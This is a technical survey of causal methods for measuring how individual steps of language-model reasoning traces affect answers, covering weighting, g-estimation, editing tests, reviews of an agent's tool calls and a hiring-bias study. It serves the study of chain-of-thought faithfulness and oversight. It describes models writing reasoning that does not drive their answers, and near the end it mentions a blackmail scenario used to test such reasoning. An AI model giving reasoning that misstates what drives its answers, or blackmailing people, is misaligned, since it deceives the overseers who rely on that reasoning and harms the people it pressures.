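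The gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model reasons, because the procedure used the correct answers to decide what to keep. The necessity scores also measure more than the loss of one step. To stop a removed step from returning, the procedure requires each new continuation to differ in meaning from everything in the original from that step onwards. An early step can therefore score as necessary because of what later steps contributed. The model that scores the continuations also rates their coherence as well as their answers, so a step can count as necessary because the text is less coherent without it.

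Training on the pruned traces is a better test of their value, since the trained model has to answer new questions by itself. The researchers trained small models on 1,229 traces, either pruned or full. With DeepScaleR-1.5B, pruned traces led to 91.7% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 82.8% for full traces and 84.6% before training. With a small DeepSeek model, full traces did better, at 81.6% compared with 78.2%. In both cases, the model trained on pruned traces wrote solutions that were about 30% to 40% shorter.

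## Estimating effects from traces already recorded: weighting and g-estimation

A researcher can rerun a language model from any prefix, so they may not need to estimate a step's effect from existing traces.

Recorded traces are still worth using, partly because resampling takes a lot of compute, about 600 million tokens for 20 traces at the scale Bogdan and colleagues used. Outside researchers also can't resample some traces, because the company hides the reasoning or has withdrawn the model, or because the agent was dealing with a real customer. And many questions are about a kind of step across thousands of problems, such as whether self-checks help. For those, a large and varied collection of traces is more useful than a few traces resampled many times.

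Researchers already analyse such collections, but mostly to look for associations. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labelled the parts of 500 traces from five open models and fitted a regression to predict which answers were correct. Correct traces more often had explicit checking near the beginning and end. The paper suggests that training models towards such patterns might improve their reasoning. The regression is weak evidence for this, because it could be confounded in the same way that made a useful self-check look harmful in the invented maths example. Robins's other two g-methods, inverse probability weighting and g-estimation, use the same kind of records and correct for the confounding.

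### Counting unlikely traces more heavily

Inverse probability weighting gives each trace a weight equal to one divided by the probability of the choices the model made in it. For the plan A, the expression L and the check C in the invented example:

weight = 1 / [P(A) × P(C | A, L)]

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) informally describes the denominator of the weight as the "probability that a subject had the treatment history he did indeed have". The model plans half the time and checks 20% of its clean expressions, so a trace with a plan, a clean expression and a check has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. It stands for itself and nine similar traces in which the model left out the plan or the check.

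| Plan and check | Expression | Traces | Correct | Weight | Weighted traces | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Clean | 800 | 720 | 10 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Both | Messy | 800 | 320 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Neither | Clean | 1,600 | 1,120 | 2.5 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Neither | Messy | 600 | 120 | 10 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

The weighted success rates are 0.80 with both steps and 0.40 with neither, the same as with the g-formula. Only half of the recorded traces with both steps have a clean expression, but weighting raises that share to the 80% that a plan produces.

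Naimi and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general, under the same three assumptions. To use the g-formula, the researcher must know the probabilities of everything that happens between and after the chosen steps, while weighting requires only the probabilities of the steps themselves.

For a model with public weights, a researcher can get those probabilities by running the recorded text through the model once. For 10,000 traces of 4,200 tokens, the model reads 42 million tokens, not much more than the 30 million it takes to resample a single trace of that length. But a researcher who can do this can also rerun the model. When rerunning is impossible, the researcher usually has to estimate the probabilities from the logs, unless somebody stored them when the traces were recorded.

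### A formula for many combinations of steps

Two yes-or-no steps give four combinations to compare, but 20 steps give more than a million, and most of those will never appear in the logs. A marginal structural model deals with this by assuming a formula for the average potential outcome. In the invented example, the correct formula is:

E[Y(a, c)] = 0.4 + 0.2a + 0.2c

A marginal structural model is called marginal because it averages over everything else, including the quality of the expression, and structural because it describes potential outcomes instead of recorded ones.

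Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against confusing this formula with the weighting. The formula is an assumption about effects, and weighting is a way to estimate its coefficients. In practice, the weights come from a separate model of how likely each treatment was, and a mistake in that model causes a different error from a mistake in the formula. In their invented cohort of 15,000 people, two treatments change a risk by −14 and −4 percentage points. If the formula forces the two effects to be equal, weighting gives −9 for each. If the formula is right but the treatment model omits an interaction, the estimates are −11.9 and −4.5.

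Analysts often use stabilised weights, which are less extreme. *Weighted Tensor Completion for Time-Series Causal Inference* (2019) writes them as a product over time, where At is the treatment at time t:

stabilised weight = Π P(At | earlier treatments) / P(At | earlier treatments and everything else so far)

The model checks 32% of the traces that have a plan, so a trace with a plan, a clean expression and a check has a stabilised weight of 0.32/0.2 = 1.6 instead of 10. Among traces with both steps, stabilising multiplies every weight by the same number, so the estimate is still 0.80. Stabilising helps when a formula pools many combinations of steps, because rare combinations no longer count as much as common ones.

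*Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments* (2024) points out, however, that if the formula is only an approximation, the choice of weights changes the quantity being estimated. In the cohort of 15,000, the formula that wrongly assumes equal effects gives −9.0 points with ordinary weights but about −8.7 with stabilised ones, and a larger sample wouldn't remove the difference. Shinozaki and Suzuki add that stabilised weights aren't always valid for rules that respond to the history, such as checking only after a messy expression.

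### Exact sentences are too improbable

The weights in the example never exceed 10 because "a plan" and "a check" are broad categories. Weights for exact sentences can be much larger. If a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the sentence has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, and a weight of about 1,250. Of 10,000 traces that reach that point, about eight will contain the sentence. Weights multiply over sentences, so a pair of such sentences has a weight of about 1.6 million, and almost certainly none of the 10,000 traces will contain the pair.

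The effective sample size shows how much information survives the weighting:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

This is roughly the number of equally weighted traces that would give the same precision. In the invented example, the 1,600 traces with both steps are equivalent to about 1,180, and the 2,200 with neither are equivalent to about 1,430. These losses are mild, but they compound as the number of steps grows. Suppose a longer trace gives the model several chances to check, each after an expression that is equally likely to be clean or messy, and a researcher wants to estimate the success rate if the model checked every time. Then 10,000 traces are equivalent to about 3,200 with one chance to check, about 34 with five, and less than one with ten.

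The weights also have to use the probabilities the software actually sampled from, which depend on settings such as temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and Bogdan and colleagues used 0.6. At that temperature, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, the software will pick the first about 80% of the time. Twenty such picks in a row have a weight of about 78, the inverse of their combined probability. A researcher who used the raw probabilities would overstate that weight by a factor of 16.

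Top-p sampling distorts the weights less but can remove examples altogether. Bogdan and colleagues set it at 0.95, which discards at most 5% of the probability at each token, so ignoring it inflates the weight of a 20-token sentence by at most a factor of 2.8. But if top-p sampling discards a token that a sentence needs after a given prefix, the logs contain no traces to weight for that sentence and prefix.

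### Grouping sentences into types

A model may write one particular self-check with a probability of 0.0008, and a self-check of some kind with a probability of 0.3. Using types therefore makes the weights manageable, but the probability of a type is harder to get because it is the sum of the probabilities of every sentence that counts as a check, and nobody can list them all. Researchers who can run the model could estimate it by sampling only the next sentence 100 times and counting the checks. In traces like those of Bogdan and colleagues, this would take about 2,900 tokens per position, compared with about 210,000 for 100 complete continuations. Researchers who can't run the model would have to fit a classifier to labelled logs, and the classifier could be wrong in the way Shinozaki and Suzuki describe.

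The estimate is then an average over different sentences. If the weights account for the full prefix, it is the effect of making the model write one of the checks it would naturally write there. This effect is well defined but can hide large differences between checks, such as the one between the two geometry checks that began with the same words. Weighting on labels alone also fails where the g-formula does. In the version of the example where hard problems lead to more checks, both give 0.32 instead of 0.40.

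Even broad types can be nearly certain or nearly impossible at a given point. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, call this the main obstacle to studying sequences of text, because earlier passages may almost determine what comes next. To address it, they use a stochastic intervention, which changes how often a feature appears instead of forcing it to be present or absent.

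For example, a researcher could estimate what would happen if the odds of a self-check doubled at every point. In the invented example, the chance of a check would rise from 0.20 to 0.33 after a clean expression and from 0.80 to 0.89 after a messy one, and the success rate would rise from 0.588 to 0.611. No trace would need a weight above 1.67. This question is more modest than asking what would happen if the model always checked, but a researcher can answer it from the logs. A small change in how often the model checks is also closer to what further training might achieve.

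### Solving backwards from the last step

A marginal structural model averages over the expression, so it can't show whether a check helps more after a messy expression than after a clean one. A structural nested model can. It has one equation for each step, and each equation describes a blip, which is the effect of that step given the history so far and a stated rule for what happens afterwards. If the rule is that the model writes no later check, the equations for the invented example are:

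- Check: E[Y(a, c) − Y(a, 0) | a, l, c] = ψC × c
- Plan: E[Y(a, 0) − Y(0, 0) | a] = ψA × a

G-estimation finds the unknown values ψC and ψA by starting with the last step:

1. Compare traces with the same plan status and the same quality of expression. A check raises the success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.4, so ψC is 0.2.
2. Score each trace 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, then subtract 0.2 from every trace with a check. The averages are now what they would have been if the model had never checked.
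3. Compare the adjusted averages. They are 0.664 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.60 with a plan and 0.512 − 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.40 without one, so ψA is also 0.2.

The two blips add up to the joint effect of 0.40.

Real histories are too varied to compare group by group, so Naimi and colleagues use an equation instead. If exchangeability holds, then once the check's effect has gone from the scores, what remains should be unrelated to whether the model checked, given the history. With a single value of ψC for all histories, this leads to:

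ψC = Σ Y × (C − p) / Σ C × (C − p)

Here p is the probability of a check given the history. In the invented example, the sums are 320 and 1,600, and their ratio is again 0.2.

The term C − p makes g-estimation much more stable than weighting when a step is almost certain. Suppose the model checks 99% of the time after some history. With weighting, a rare trace without a check counts as 100 traces and can change the estimate a lot. In g-estimation, C − p is 0.01 for nearly all of these traces and never larger than 1 in size, so that history contributes little. The estimate relies mostly on histories where checking and not checking are both fairly likely.

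Applying that estimate to the other histories is valid only if the blip equation is right. Suppose a check adds 0.4 after a messy expression and nothing after a clean one, but the analyst assumes a single value. G-estimation then gives 0.16 for the check. Subtracting 0.16 leaves part of the check's real effect in the scores, and the plan's blip comes out at 0.11 instead of 0.20. Allowing ψC to depend on the expression would correct both numbers, but the analyst has to anticipate that dependence or find it in the data. Shinozaki and Suzuki consider g-estimation theoretically superior, and suggest that epidemiologists seldom use it because the theory is complex and the results are hard to interpret.

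### Blips, resampling and advantages

Resampling gave the plan an effect of 0.152, and g-estimation gives it a blip of 0.2. Both are correct, but they measure the plan's effect under different rules for later checks. The blip of 0.2 is the effect when no check follows, with or without a plan. Under resampling, the model goes on checking as usual, which partly makes up for a missing plan. A structural nested model can use either rule, so anyone reporting a blip has to say which one they used.

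Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outcomes, has a quantity closely related to the blip. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* treats a trace as a series of decisions and scores each step s, written after prefix h, by its advantage:

advantage(h, s) = Q(h, s) − V(h)

V is the expected reward from the prefix, such as the chance of a correct answer, and Q is the expected reward after adding the step. The unfiltered effect described earlier is an advantage, Q − V.

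A blip compares taking a step with not taking it, as the filtered effect does, so the rule that links filtered and unfiltered effects also links blips and advantages. For a yes-or-no step with probability p and a blip of b when the model behaves as usual afterwards:

- advantage of taking the step = (1 − p) × b
- advantage of leaving it out = −p × b

After a messy expression, the invented model checks 80% of the time, and a check adds 0.2. Writing the check therefore has an advantage of 0.04, and omitting it, −0.16. The difference between these advantages, 0.2, is the blip. A training method that assigns credit by advantage would give this model little credit for checking but a large penalty for skipping the check.

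Shinozaki and Suzuki note that computing the g-formula by fitting regressions backwards from the outcome is equivalent to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique.

### Randomised reviews of an agent's actions

No published study appears to have applied weighting or g-estimation to the sentences of a chain of thought. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a similar gap in work on AI agents, where researchers tracing the causes of failures have been "rebuilding mediation analysis without consulting it".

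The closest application is *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which used both methods to study whether reviewing an agent's actions helps. In τ-bench Retail, a benchmark with simulated shoppers, a customer-support agent looks up accounts and changes orders by calling software tools. Each time the agent proposed a call, the experimenters randomly chose, with equal probability, whether to run it directly or send it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent attempted each of the 228 tasks ten times, producing 2,280 runs.

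A review can change everything the agent does afterwards, including which calls it proposes, so the runs have treatment-confounder feedback. But the experimenters set the probability of a review at one half, so they didn't need to estimate it.

For the effect of one review when later reviews are still random, Sawarni and colleagues used augmented inverse probability weighting. This method predicts the outcome with and without a review, then uses the weights to correct the predictions. If m1 and m0 are the predicted success rates with and without a review, e is the probability of a review and A is 1 for a reviewed call, each call contributes:

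m1 − m0 + (A/e) × (Y − m1) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e)) × (Y − m0)

Suppose the true success rates at some point are 0.8 with review and 0.6 without, but the predictions are 0.7 and 0.6, so the predicted effect is 0.1. Reviewed runs succeed 0.1 more often than predicted, on average. They are half of the runs and each counts double, so the correction adds 0.1 and brings the estimate to 0.2, the true effect. Because e is known, the method is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and better predictions only reduce the noise.

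With GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviewing calls had a positive estimated effect, both for calls that read the shop's database and for calls that changed it. For individual tools, the evidence of an effect was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls had almost no effect on average, although reviewing requests for account details seemed to help.

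Sawarni and colleagues also estimated the effect of whole policies, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else. Weighting is poorly suited to this, because a run with ten proposed calls has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given policy throughout. So they used g-estimation, and described each decision with 24 features, including the proposed tool and whether an earlier call had failed. They divided each run into four phases, the first before the agent had identified the customer and the last after its first successful change. They then solved for the blips, starting with the last phase and working back to the first.

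To turn blips into a policy's success rate, they corrected each recorded run at every point where the policy would have acted differently:

success under the policy = average of [Y + Σ (policy's choice − actual choice) × blip]

The same formula works in the invented maths example. The overall success rate is 0.588, half of the traces lack a plan and 56% lack a check. If every trace had both, the success rate would therefore be 0.588 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.80.

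To test g-estimation, Sawarni and colleagues ran nine review policies directly on GPT-5 nano, with 456 runs for each. All nine did better than never reviewing, both in the direct runs and according to g-estimation. The direct estimate fell inside the 95% interval from g-estimation for eight of the nine. This is encouraging, because g-estimation depends on an equation for the blips that could easily have been wrong. But a success rate from 456 runs has a standard error of up to 2.3 percentage points, and the rate for never reviewing adds noise, so the test could miss errors of several points.

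The randomised runs cost as much as testing five policies directly, so they save money only when a researcher wants to compare more than five. Researchers can also use the runs to answer questions they think of later. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, Sawarni and colleagues used one randomised experiment per agent to estimate effects for 49 groups of calls. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing all calls about time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8), while reviewing only the calls that build a timestamp raised it by 6.9 (1.2 to 12.6). With 49 groups, two or three such intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising groups in a new trial.

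Someone could run a similar experiment on reasoning text by flipping a coin at the end of each sentence and inserting a self-check on heads. Each check would then have a known probability of one half instead of a tiny one. The experiment would measure the effect of inserted checks, though, and the model's own checks might work differently. As another extension, Sawarni and colleagues suggest intervening when an agent contradicts itself or seems overconfident, which would require a reliable way to detect such moments.

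Known probabilities are also useful when several models work together. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a router chooses one of K candidate outputs from different agents. It splits a small probability ε equally among them, so each is chosen with probability at least ε/K and no weight can exceed K/ε. With four candidates and ε = 0.2, the largest possible weight is 20.

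### Testing a claim about biased résumé decisions

Macar and colleagues also used their résumé study to test for bias. They estimated the effects of clusters of similar sentences from 500 traces per version of each résumé. The versions differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Clusters that favoured an interview tended to be more common for Black women than for White men (correlation 0.25, p = 0.004).

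That correlation is evidence that names affect which arguments the model writes, because the experimenters assigned the names and measured the effects by resampling. The evidence is weak, since the correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation between clusters. The paper says there are 32 clusters per résumé in one place but implies 16 in another, and the p-value is consistent with 16.

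The estimated effect of a type of sentence can vary across clusters. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. The model may have gone on to dismiss the worry in those four cases. The difference could also be due to chance, because with one continuation on each side of a sentence, an average over 1,000 sentences has a standard error of up to 2.2 points.

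Macar and colleagues also report that the appearance of these sentences mediates, on average, 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's name on the decision. They estimated this without resampling, using a regression on the finished traces with the name and 16 sentence clusters as predictors. This regression has the problem that weighting and g-estimation were developed to solve.

Suppose the model offers an interview to 50% of one group and 40% of the other, and always writes "Therefore, the answer is no" before it refuses. Adding that sentence to the regression would remove the whole 10-point gap, so the sentence would appear to mediate 100% of the effect. But Macar and colleagues found that the sentence barely affects the decision. The paper doesn't list the 16 clusters in the regression, but at least one cluster in its appendix, "So maybe yes", comes close to stating the decision.

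Random assignment of names makes the estimate of the name's total effect trustworthy, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the model generated the sentences in response to its earlier reasoning. The regression also assumes that the clusters don't affect one another, when an early remark about seniority may lead to several later ones. The 77.5% figure is fragile too, because it is an average of ratios. If a name changes the interview rate by 2 percentage points, an error of 1 point in the mediated part changes the mediated share by 50 percentage points. The average includes all eight résumés, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five.

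The 77.5% figure is a reasonable measure of how well the sentences statistically account for the gap, which is close to how Macar and colleagues describe it. It doesn't establish that the bias would fall by that much if the model stopped writing those sentences.

A researcher could get a better estimate by multiplying each cluster's resampled effect by the difference in how often the cluster appears for the two groups, then adding up the results. The largest effect in the appendix is 7.5 points, for "But the question is whether he should be interviewed". If the paper uses natural logarithms, that sentence was about 21% more common for Black women in that résumé. Even if it appeared once in every trace for Black women, it would account for only about 1.3 points of difference in the interview rate. The paper doesn't report the total over all clusters.

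### Estimators for other kinds of text

Nakamura and Imai built their method for experiments in which people read a text and then answer a question. They reanalysed surveys of about 4,000 people who had read short arguments about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Some of the texts mentioned an American commitment to Hong Kong, and the mention appeared at different points. They passed each text through an open language model, used the model's internal representations to summarise everything else in the text that might influence readers, and fitted a marginal structural model. They found that the effect of mentioning the commitment depended on where it appeared.

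A similar method could in principle handle the prefix of a reasoning trace, which is too long and varied to describe with a few labels. It would assume what Nakamura and Imai call sequential separability, meaning that the treatment can change while the other features of the same passage stay fixed. For example, an argument that affects a reader's opinion of Hong Kong can be added to a text without changing the surrounding wording. But a self-check that finds an error can't leave out the error, so researchers have to count the discovery as part of the treatment instead of adjusting for it.

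*Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) studies people who work with a model over several rounds of text. It calls its method G-estimation, but the calculation is a simulated g-formula, which draws the intermediate text variables from a fitted distribution and averages the predicted outcomes without solving for blips.

Conversations add a further difficulty, because the person and the model shape the text together. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot. A therapist may make the rude chatbot more civil, while an internet troll may make it ruder. Random assignment identifies the effect of being given the rude chatbot, but not the effect of a rude conversation, because the participants' characters influence how rude the conversation becomes and may also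 influence their answers afterwards.

The same distinction applies to a common test of whether self-checks help, which adds "check your work" to a random half of the prompts. Comparing the two halves gives the effect of the instruction rather than the effect of a check, since the instruction may also lead the model to plan more carefully or write more. Comparing traces with and without a check, even within the instructed half, brings back the original confounding, because the model still determines when a check occurs.

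## Deleting and rewriting reasoning text

Editing a step and checking whether the answer changes takes less compute. It requires one altered copy of a trace, while resampling requires hundreds of continuations and weighting requires thousands of recorded runs. The experimenter can keep the reasoning that follows the edit, remove it, or have the model write it again, and this choice affects what the test measures.

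| Test | The edit | Later reasoning | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain and ask for the answer | Removed | Joint effect of everything after the cut |
| Added mistake | Replace one sentence with a wrong version | Rewritten | Total effect of the mistake |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening sentences | Rewritten | Total effect of their wording |
| Filler | Replace the whole chain with dots | None left | Effect of the whole chain |
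| Masking or deletion | Blank out or delete one passage | Kept | Direct effect of that passage |

### The tests from 2023

The first four tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

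The truncation test cut each chain after every sentence in turn and measured how often the answer differed from the one the full chain gave. Averaged over the cuts, the answer changed 44% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, 26% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and 12% or less on each of the other six sets. These rates didn't match how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model's answers can depend on reasoning text that barely improves them.

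For the mistake test, a version of the model without the final training rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the main model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Mistakes changed the answer 52% of the time on AQuA, 31% on LogiQA and 7% to 23% on the other datasets.

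These rates are higher than the truncation rates on every set, but some of the difference may be noise. Lanham and colleagues compared each new answer with the original answer, and a model that rewrites its reasoning can change its answer even if the edit had no effect. In the invented maths example, one run ends correctly and the other doesn't in about 48% of pairs of independent runs. A harmless edit to the opening words would therefore appear to change the result in nearly half of all traces. Resampling avoids this problem by also letting the model continue from the original sentence and comparing the two sets of answers. The noise must be small on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, because only 7% of answers changed, but it could be much larger on AQuA.

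Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that the model's choice of words carries useful hidden information. The paraphrasing model wasn't given the question, so it couldn't add its own solution. Filler dots didn't raise accuracy above the level reached with no reasoning, so extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of a chain of thought in this model.

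Larger models seemed to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, had already reported that larger models appeared to ignore parts of their reasoning more often. This is probably because larger models can answer more questions without any reasoning text. On addition problems, dependence on the text fell as models grew and as the sums got easier.

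Researchers still use modified versions of these tests. Zaman and Srivastava replace the entire chain with a single "..." because they found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model relied on its reasoning for school maths problems, but that corrupting a Gemma model's reasoning made it more accurate on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles.

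The biggest change is in the traces. A model has little room to recover from a mistake in a four-sentence chain, but the traces in *Thought Anchors* were much longer and often included backtracking. If a modern model reaches the same answer after a mistake, it may have ignored the mistaken sentence or corrected the error.

### Keeping the later text

Suppose an experimenter deletes the plan from a trace in the invented maths example and leaves the expression and the check unchanged. The chance of a correct answer is 0.2 + 0.5L + 0.2C, which doesn't include the plan, so the deletion has an effect of 0 in every trace, although the plan's total effect is 0.152.

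The same test overstates the importance of the expression, giving 0.50 instead of 0.38, because the model can't respond to a messy expression with extra checks.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, used such a test to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce in training. They replaced a span, such as "23 + 45 = 68", with placeholder tokens of the same length, kept everything after it, and measured how far the log probability of the final answer fell. The placeholders keep later tokens at their original positions, whereas deleting the span would shift them.

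Khandoga and colleagues classed 10.9% of 13,737 spans in solutions to school maths problems as critical. Masking another 3.5% made the answer more likely. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among critical spans as among those of low importance, while set-up sentences such as "let x denote" were only about a third as common. They describe the set-up as necessary scaffolding that isn't causally important for the answer. But a set-up sentence affects the answer by shaping the equations that follow, and they left those equations in place when they masked the set-up. Their result shows that the model doesn't need to reread the set-up once it has the equations.

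The scores do contain useful information. Weighting high-scoring spans more heavily in training raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points on three small models, and reversing the weights lowered it. But with three training runs per setting, only one of the three gains in final accuracy was statistically significant.

### AttriCoT: every pair of steps at once

The tests so far measure effects on the answer. Wei and colleagues developed AttriCoT to estimate how much each part of one specific trace supports every later part. It works as follows:

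1. Split the prompt into S units and the output, including the answer, into T units. A unit is usually a sentence.
2. Make S + T altered copies of the text, each with one unit deleted and all the others kept.
3. Run the model once over each copy without generating anything. A single run gives the probability of every token given the text before it, so it covers all the later units.
4. For each output unit, average the log probabilities of its tokens, and fit a linear equation that predicts this average from which earlier units are present.

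The equation for output unit t is:

average log probability of unit t = γt + Σ βit × (1 if unit i is present, 0 if not) + error

The sum runs over all earlier units, and βit is the importance of unit i for unit t. The triangle trace has eight units, counting the prompt as one. Scoring all 28 arrows in its causal graph takes eight runs, plus one over the unaltered text. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, the model has to read about 600,000 tokens, whereas resampling would require it to write 30 million.

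With one unit deleted at a time and no penalty on large coefficients, the best-fitting βit is the log probability with unit i minus the log probability without it. If deleting "c² = 169" lowers the average log probability of "c = 13 cm" from −0.1 to −1.2, the score is 1.1. The linear equation adds to this subtraction only when some copies have several units missing. Even then, it has no term for interactions, so it can't represent two sentences that each make the other unnecessary. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a linear equation is limited.

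Researchers tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five sets of problems. For each output unit, they deleted the earlier units that a method ranked highest and measured how far the output unit's log probability fell. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 for one Llama-based model, against 196 for the better version of a masking method from *Thought Anchors* and 136 for the best results from asking a language model to rank the units. AttriCoT scored highest in almost all the tests. Doubling the number of runs by deleting random pairs of units raised its scores on the school maths problems by less than 1%.

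This test favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT ranks units by how much deleting each one lowers a log probability, and the test scores the ranking by the same measure. The result shows that single deletions predict the effect of several deletions fairly well. The test does not measure whether they predict what the model would write instead.

An analyst also cannot combine the scores into total effects. In an ordinary linear causal model, the analyst can multiply the coefficients along each path and add the products. That fails here because each equation's input is whether earlier units are present, while its output is the probability of one exact wording. Without "c² = 169", the model may be unlikely to write "c = 13 cm" in those words but still very likely to work out the length.

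AttriCoT is better suited to describing how the parts of a trace relate to each other. Wei and colleagues found that the first output units depend heavily on the prompt. This dependence falls as the model builds on its own text, then rises again between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through. They suggest that the model is checking a candidate answer against the question at that point, but haven't yet tested this.

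### Editing a checklist

With free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having models fill in a structure that fully determines the answer. In RiceChem, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, and the grade is the number marked true. In one example, the model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false and asked for the grade again, the model answered 6.

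The other tasks were AVeriTeC, where answers to sub-questions determine a verdict on a claim; TabFact, where a query determines whether a statement about a table is true; and CRUXEval, where a record of a program's variables determines its output. The figures below are averages over the 12 models:

| Task | Answer matches the model's own structure | Answer follows the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
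| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

An answer that agrees with the model's structure is weak evidence that the structure produced it. The clearest case is the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on CRUXEval. Its answers matched its own record of the variables 74% of the time but followed an edited record only 17% of the time. A strong model can work out the output from the program itself, which is still in the prompt.

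A model that doesn't follow an edited record isn't necessarily at fault. For example, a program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result returns 8 when run on 3. If the record is edited to give the middle value as 7 instead of 4, a model that follows it should answer 14. A model that answers 8 fails the test, even though it gives the program's actual output.

Telling models that the structure takes priority and that someone may have edited it had mixed results. It should have helped if the models were only correcting what looked like errors. The strongest such instruction raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B passed both checks from 52% to 63% on RiceChem, lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC, and left it at 30% on CRUXEval.

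Letting the model pass the structure to a program that calculates the answer almost closed the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it, leaving less than 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the problem is the difficulty of working out the answer from the structure. However, the tool also stops the model from taking the shortcut of answering straight from the prompt, since the model only has to copy the structure. This could also explain the improvement, and Somov and colleagues favour the shortcut explanation for CRUXEval.

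Most models followed an edit more often when it spoiled a correct structure than when it repaired an incorrect one, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. This is discouraging for a doctor or teacher who hopes to fix a model's decision by correcting its checklist. But the two kinds of edit were applied to different cases, because only a structure that the model got wrong can be repaired. The cases it got wrong are probably harder, and whatever misled the model the first time is still in the prompt. Giving the model both the correct and the spoiled structure for every case would remove this difference between the cases.

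### Steps that look decorative

In 2025, Zhao, Sun and colleagues set out to separate the steps a model uses from those that only look like reasoning, which they call decorative. They add small random amounts to the numbers in a step and then make the model answer immediately. To catch steps that merely back up earlier ones, they do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those corrupted too. If c is the earlier text, s the step, and c′ and s′ are their corrupted versions, the score is:

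½ × |P(answer | c, s) − P(answer | c, s′)| + ½ × |P(answer | c′, s) − P(answer | c′, s′)|

The second half improves on tests that corrupt one step at a time. In the earlier example, either of two sentences is enough to raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9. Corrupting the second sentence has no effect while the first is intact, but lowers the chance by 0.7 once the first is corrupted. The score is the average of these effects, 0.35, which is also the sentence's Shapley value. Apart from its use of absolute values, the score is a Shapley value with only two players, the step and everything before it.

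On AIME competition problems, a Qwen-2.5 model's steps averaged a score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. About 12% of its self-checks scored below 0.005, as did 21% of a Nemotron model's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most steps are decorative.

The scores seem to track a difference in the models' internal activations. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference between activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it read a step it had been ignoring could make it follow the errors in that step.

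A low score means that the exact numbers in a step made little difference to what the model could answer at that moment, so "decorative" is still too strong a word for the step. As with forced-answer importance, making the model answer at once hides the value of a plan that it would have carried out later. This method also can't corrupt a plan that contains no numbers. Halfway through a hard problem, a model forced to answer will usually be wrong whatever the last step contains, which would help explain why later steps scored higher on average.

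### Text the model would not have written

All these edits give the model text that it would probably never have produced. Macar and colleagues call such text off-policy, and call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point. An off-policy sentence may read so oddly that it doesn't affect the model's answer. The experimenter would then conclude that the model's reasoning has no effect on its answer, when only the inserted sentence had none.

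They compared on-policy and off-policy text in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as doubts, ethical concerns or suggestions of another approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those close in meaning to the target.

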